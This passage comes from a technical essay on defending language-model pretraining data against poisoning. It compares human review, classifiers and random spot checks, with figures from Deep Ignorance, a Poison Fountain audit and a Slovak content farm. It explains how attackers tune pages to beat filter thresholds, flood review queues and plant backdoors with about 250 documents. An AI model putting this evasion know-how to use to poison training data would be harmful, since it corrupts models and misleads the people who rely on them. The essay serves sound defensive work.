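With a review cost c of 0.2, documents that score between 0.2 and 0.8 go to human review. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the review cost differ between items, so a 10,000-word page, which takes longer to review, would have a narrower band than a short one.

A data filter's two kinds of error also have different costs. Let a be the cost of losing a good document, b the cost of admitting an evading one and r the cost of a review. Discarding then costs p × a on average and keeping costs (1 − p) × b. If reviewers are always right, a review pays when

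r / a < p < 1 − r / b

Suppose a one-minute review costs 25 cents, at $15 an hour, a good document is worth $1, and an evading one does $100 of damage. Review is then worthwhile when the probability that a document is good is between 0.25 and 0.9975, so reviewers should mostly read pages that look good.

The same formula implies that almost no ordinary web page is worth reviewing individually. If a good page is worth less than 25 cents, r / a is greater than 1 and the band is empty, because throwing away a doubtful page costs less than reading it. At Olmo 3's filtering costs, a replacement page costs a tiny fraction of a cent as long as there is more web to process. Human review is worth paying for where good text is scarce, as in a small language, or where one judgement decides whether to keep many pages.

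Chow's rule also needs exact probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that these are impossible to know in practice. The paper describes an alternative that limits the share of cases the classifier may escalate. A developer with enough reviewers for 400,000 documents would then escalate the 400,000 most doubtful ones.

### A staged filter that escalates to a classifier

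*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, describes the best-documented staged filter for pretraining data. The filter's second stage uses a classifier rather than a human reviewer. The team wanted to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons, and used knowledge that is harmless in itself as a stand-in for those facts.

The first stage checks each document against a list of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. On the team's test documents, this stage caught 98% of those it was meant to catch, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. It escalated 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a short final phase of training on selected text.

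The second stage is ModernBERT, a small language model that the team trained to recognise the unwanted material. It scores long documents in chunks and removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. This threshold is so low that the classifier keeps only documents it scores as almost certainly harmless. It still kept nearly half of the escalated annealing documents, so the two stages together removed 4.96% of all annealing documents, compared with 9.36% for the list alone. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed only 2.02%.

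Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Using the classifier only on the annealing data lowered this to 0.61%. The team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model for each combination of filters. In the table, "list" means filtering with the keyword list alone. Guessing would score 25% on both tests of weapons-related biology. The fill-in test scores each possible answer without showing the model the alternatives.

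| Pretraining data | Annealing data | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Weapons-related biology, fill-in | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

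Every filter brought the fill-in score close to chance. Filtering with the list alone throughout lowered the MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%. Adding the classifier for the annealing data brought it back to 44.8%, with little change in weapons-related knowledge. The higher general average in that row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improved the model.

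A person would have needed only seconds to spot some of the mistakes that remained after both stages. For example, the filter removed an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software. Losing such pages had little effect on most benchmarks, and *Deep Ignorance* describes filtering too little as a more common problem than filtering too much. But the paper did not measure the filter's error rates on the real training data, because labelling enough of that data was too difficult.

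### What it would cost to use people

If people replaced the classifier in the second stage, they would have to review 8.42% of the documents, or about 34 million in a corpus of 400 million. At one minute each and 2,000 working hours a year, this would take about 280 person-years. At $15 an hour, it would cost $8.4 million, while the compute contract for all the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* was worth $476,000. If they reviewed only 0.1% of the documents, it would take about 3 person-years and cost $100,000. Reviewing even 0.1% of the 9.7 billion pages that reached Olmo 3's quality filter would take about 80 person-years.

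One minute is also optimistic. The pretraining documents averaged about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words, which takes nearly four minutes to read at an ordinary speed and longer if the reviewer has to check a fact.

A language model is a much cheaper reviewer than a person. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) reports a measured price of $3.42 per thousand documents to classify Slovak web pages with a commercial model, or about 47 cents at raw token prices. A person who spends a minute on each document costs $250 per thousand. However, the model saw only the first 400 characters of each page.

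Human judgements affect more documents when they are used to train a classifier. *Deep Ignorance* used a large language model to label about 75,000 escalated documents, then used those labels to help train the classifier that judged millions more. One person could label that many documents in about seven and a half months. People can also check a classifier by reading samples of the documents it flags, as Chen and colleagues did with their weapons filter.

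### Whether people catch what filters miss

Zhang and colleagues ran the best test of human reviewers on poisoned text, an audit of 322 documents from Poison Fountain, the service whose text gets past C4's rules about half the time. Three team members read every document and called it defective if it contained a false factual claim, broken logic, or a nonexistent or misused software function. By majority vote, they judged 219 documents (68%) defective.

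The three people agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.92. Kappa measures how often labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It corrects for chance because labellers who call most documents defective will often agree by accident. For example, the language model Kimi-K2 matched the human majority on 80% of the documents. It called 59.6% of them defective and the people called 68.0% defective, so random labels at those rates would match on 0.596 × 0.680 + 0.404 × 0.320, or 53.5%. The model's kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535), or 0.57. Fleiss' kappa, the version for three or more labellers, uses the average agreement between pairs of labellers. A value of 0.92 here means that two of the people agreed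 on roughly 96% of the documents on average.

Kimi-K2 did best of the six language models that the team tested with the same written criteria.

| Labeller | Share called defective | Matches the human majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 68.0% | | 0.92 (with one another) |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 80% | 0.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 80% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 77% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69.3% | 74% | 0.39 |
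| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 73% | 0.31 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 55% | 0.16 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 came within two percentage points of the human defect rate, largely because its mistakes in both directions offset each other. The models came closer to people on false facts and non-existent functions, which a reader can check one sentence or line at a time. They more often missed broken logic and misused functions, which a reader has to follow the whole document to find.

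The comparison doesn't settle whether people are better than the best available models. The six models were small, cheap or older, and the team wrote one prompt and did not tune it. The audit conditions also favoured the people, who were researchers with a detailed rulebook and only 322 documents to read. Every document came from the poisoning service, so the result doesn't show how often the same people would flag legitimate pages by mistake.

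How much a reviewer catches also depends on the attack. The gibberish in the 250-document backdoor experiments would stand out to anyone who read to the end of the document. A comment that praises one aircraft maker over another contains no error, so a reviewer would probably let it through.

### Evading documents that never reach a reviewer

Human review of a borderline band can catch only documents that score inside the band. An attacker who can run the classifier will keep revising a page until it scores above the band, just as they would to beat a secret threshold. Review then adds nothing to the attacker's effort (an effort multiplier of 1), however good the reviewers are.

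Some bad text scores well even without tuning. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DCLM's classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of ordinary English pages, so its scores are a poor guide to which pages need human review. The team did not report how far above the threshold the faulty texts scored.

Šuppa and colleagues found 1.4 million machine-generated pages from a single content farm in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, the released multilingual successor to FineWeb. These pages were 5.3% of the 26.5 million Slovak documents. Their average language score was 0.98, well above the filter's cut-off of 0.667 for Slovak. The researchers also looked at three groups of documents that a cautious developer might send for review: those with language scores below 0.8, those on which other language detectors disagreed, and those with many near copies. None of these groups contained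 more than 13% of the farm's pages.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, work out how much reading a band can save against an adversary. Their system sends every decision with low confidence to an expert and spot-checks the rest at random. Let α be the share of errors that the developer is willing to miss. If an adversary controls the order and scores of the documents, the largest share that can safely go unread is

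α + (1 − α) × (share of documents scoring above the highest-scoring error)

If α is 10% and no evading document scores in the top half, 55% of the documents can go unread. But if even one evading document reaches the top score, only 10% can go unread, which is no better than reading a random 90% of the documents.

In the experiments by Gibbs and colleagues, selective auditing saved a lot of work because the errors came with low confidence scores. In one test, a language model judged whether chatbot answers were safe, and its average confidence that an answer was safe was 0.83 for safe answers and 0.05 for unsafe ones. None of the tests used pretraining data, where an attacker can tune a page to look safe.

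### Random checks of accepted text

A developer can also have people read a random sample of the documents that the filter accepted. The attacker can't avoid this by scoring higher. If k of N accepted documents are evading ones, a sample of n documents contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of k evading documents in a dataset of N, reviewers must read a random sample of about 3 × N/k documents. Finding one of 250 evading documents in a billion therefore takes about 12 million reviews, or 100 person-years at a minute each. If reviewers recognise only half of the evading documents they read, they need twice as many reviews. A sample of 12 million would contain three of the 250 on average, so the other 247 would stay in the training data unless the developer could use the first discovery to find them.

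By the same formula, random sampling works much better against large-scale pollution. A random sample of 55 documents has a 95% chance of including a page from the Slovak content farm, and a sample of 3,000 has the same chance of including a page from any source that makes up 0.1% of a corpus. A small number of random checks can therefore help protect against someone who floods the web, but they are nearly useless against an attacker who needs only 250 documents.

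Adjusting the sampling as errors turn up doesn't remove this problem. In the simplest method that Gibbs and colleagues propose, the share of missed errors can differ from its target by at least

1 / (spot-check rate × number of errors)

With 1,000 evading documents and a spot-check rate of one in a thousand, this margin is 100 percentage points, so the guarantee is meaningless. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee is weak for rare errors and offers a version that limits missed errors as a share of all documents. But 1,000 evading documents in a billion are only one in a million, so a developer could meet most such limits without reviewing any documents.

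A developer can make random checks more efficient by concentrating on the text that most influences the model. In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, that is the top 5% of pages, which it repeats most often. Reviewers would therefore read the pages the classifier is most confident about instead of borderline ones. If all 250 evading documents were among the top 50 million of a billion, finding one would take about 600,000 reviews, or 5 person-years. An attacker could respond by aiming for lower scores, but the pipeline would then repeat the documents less often.

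### Reviewing sources instead of pages

One judgement can cover many pages if they come from the same source. Šuppa and colleagues gave a language model tools for searching the Slovak corpus, counting documents and reading samples. The model looked for suspicious patterns and turned each one into a rule. In its first run, it had read 162 documents by the time it recorded the content farm, which it could describe with two web domains. Each run cost less than $3.

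A native speaker then read samples from each suspicious group mixed with random documents, without knowing which was which. Of 19 labelled pages from the farm, 14 were junk or not in Slovak, compared with 2 of 25 random documents. Those 19 labels are enough to justify a decision about 1.4 million pages, which would take one person almost 12 years to read at a minute each. About a quarter of the labelled farm pages looked usable, so removing the whole farm would also discard around 370,000 usable documents. The sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about an eighth to a half.

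Human review also kept good text from being removed in this study. The model had flagged a group of 73,835 pages as machine translations. The native speaker labelled 14 of them and found only one defective, about the same rate as in random text, so the team did not approve the rule to remove the group.

Without the search tools, a language model still found the farm by reading 300 random documents, and another found it by reading 300 documents with low language scores. Reviewing borderline documents can therefore expose a source even when it catches few of that source's pages, provided the reviewer sees where each page came from and someone follows up. The search tools were mainly useful for counting the farm's pages and working out why the filters had missed them.

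This method works only if the bad pages share a source or a pattern. Poison Fountain writes new text for every request, and Zhang and colleagues found that each error they had confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 documents, so searching for copies of a known error would find nothing else. The service also sends its output through other people's websites, which may have good pages as well. Zhang and colleagues suggest using public information instead, because Reddit users had disclosed all three addresses whose output the team found in Common Crawl. Poisoned comments on thousands of unrelated websites would be even harder to handle, since blocking the sources would also block the good pages that host them.

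### Reviewer mistakes and a flooded queue

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly flag 1% of good documents, then in a random sample of 12 million they would flag about 120,000 good documents and at most the three that evaded the filter. A second reader could check all of these in one person-year, compared with 100 for the first review. The greater danger is that a reviewer who has read a million harmless pages stops looking carefully. A supervisor can measure this by slipping known bad documents into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

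Human attention limits even small projects. In the Slovak audit, the native speaker labelled 255 of the 358 sampled documents, and the team clarified its definition of junk partway through. A language model then proposed a verdict on each rule, and the native speaker adopted these verdicts without weighing each one independently. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of content moderation, similarly observes that automation often moves human judgement to another stage instead of removing it.

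One safeguard is to require reviewers to check specific things. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit in which a cheap model sorts pages, a second model examines the suspicious ones and people make the final decision. Before the auditors publish a claim about a page, a person must check the quotation, its context, the legal or medical source and the best counterargument. These checks take much longer than a minute and are practical only because the two models have already reduced the number of cases.

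An attacker can also try to overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose a developer can review 400,000 documents and the borderline band normally holds that many. If a farm as large as the Slovak one got its 1.4 million pages into the band, reviewers could read only 22% of the documents in it. A developer who admits unread documents by default would let in about 1.1 million of the farm's pages. Discarding them would keep the farm out but lose 78% of the good documents in the band. Discarding is the safer default because those good documents would make up less than 0.1% of a corpus of 400 million documents.

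The developer can also limit how many documents from one website enter the queue. The Slovak farm used 2,851 web hosts, so a limit of ten per host would reduce its 1.4 million pages to 28,510 reviews. An attacker would then need many more websites to fill the queue, and registering or breaking into websites costs more than generating pages.
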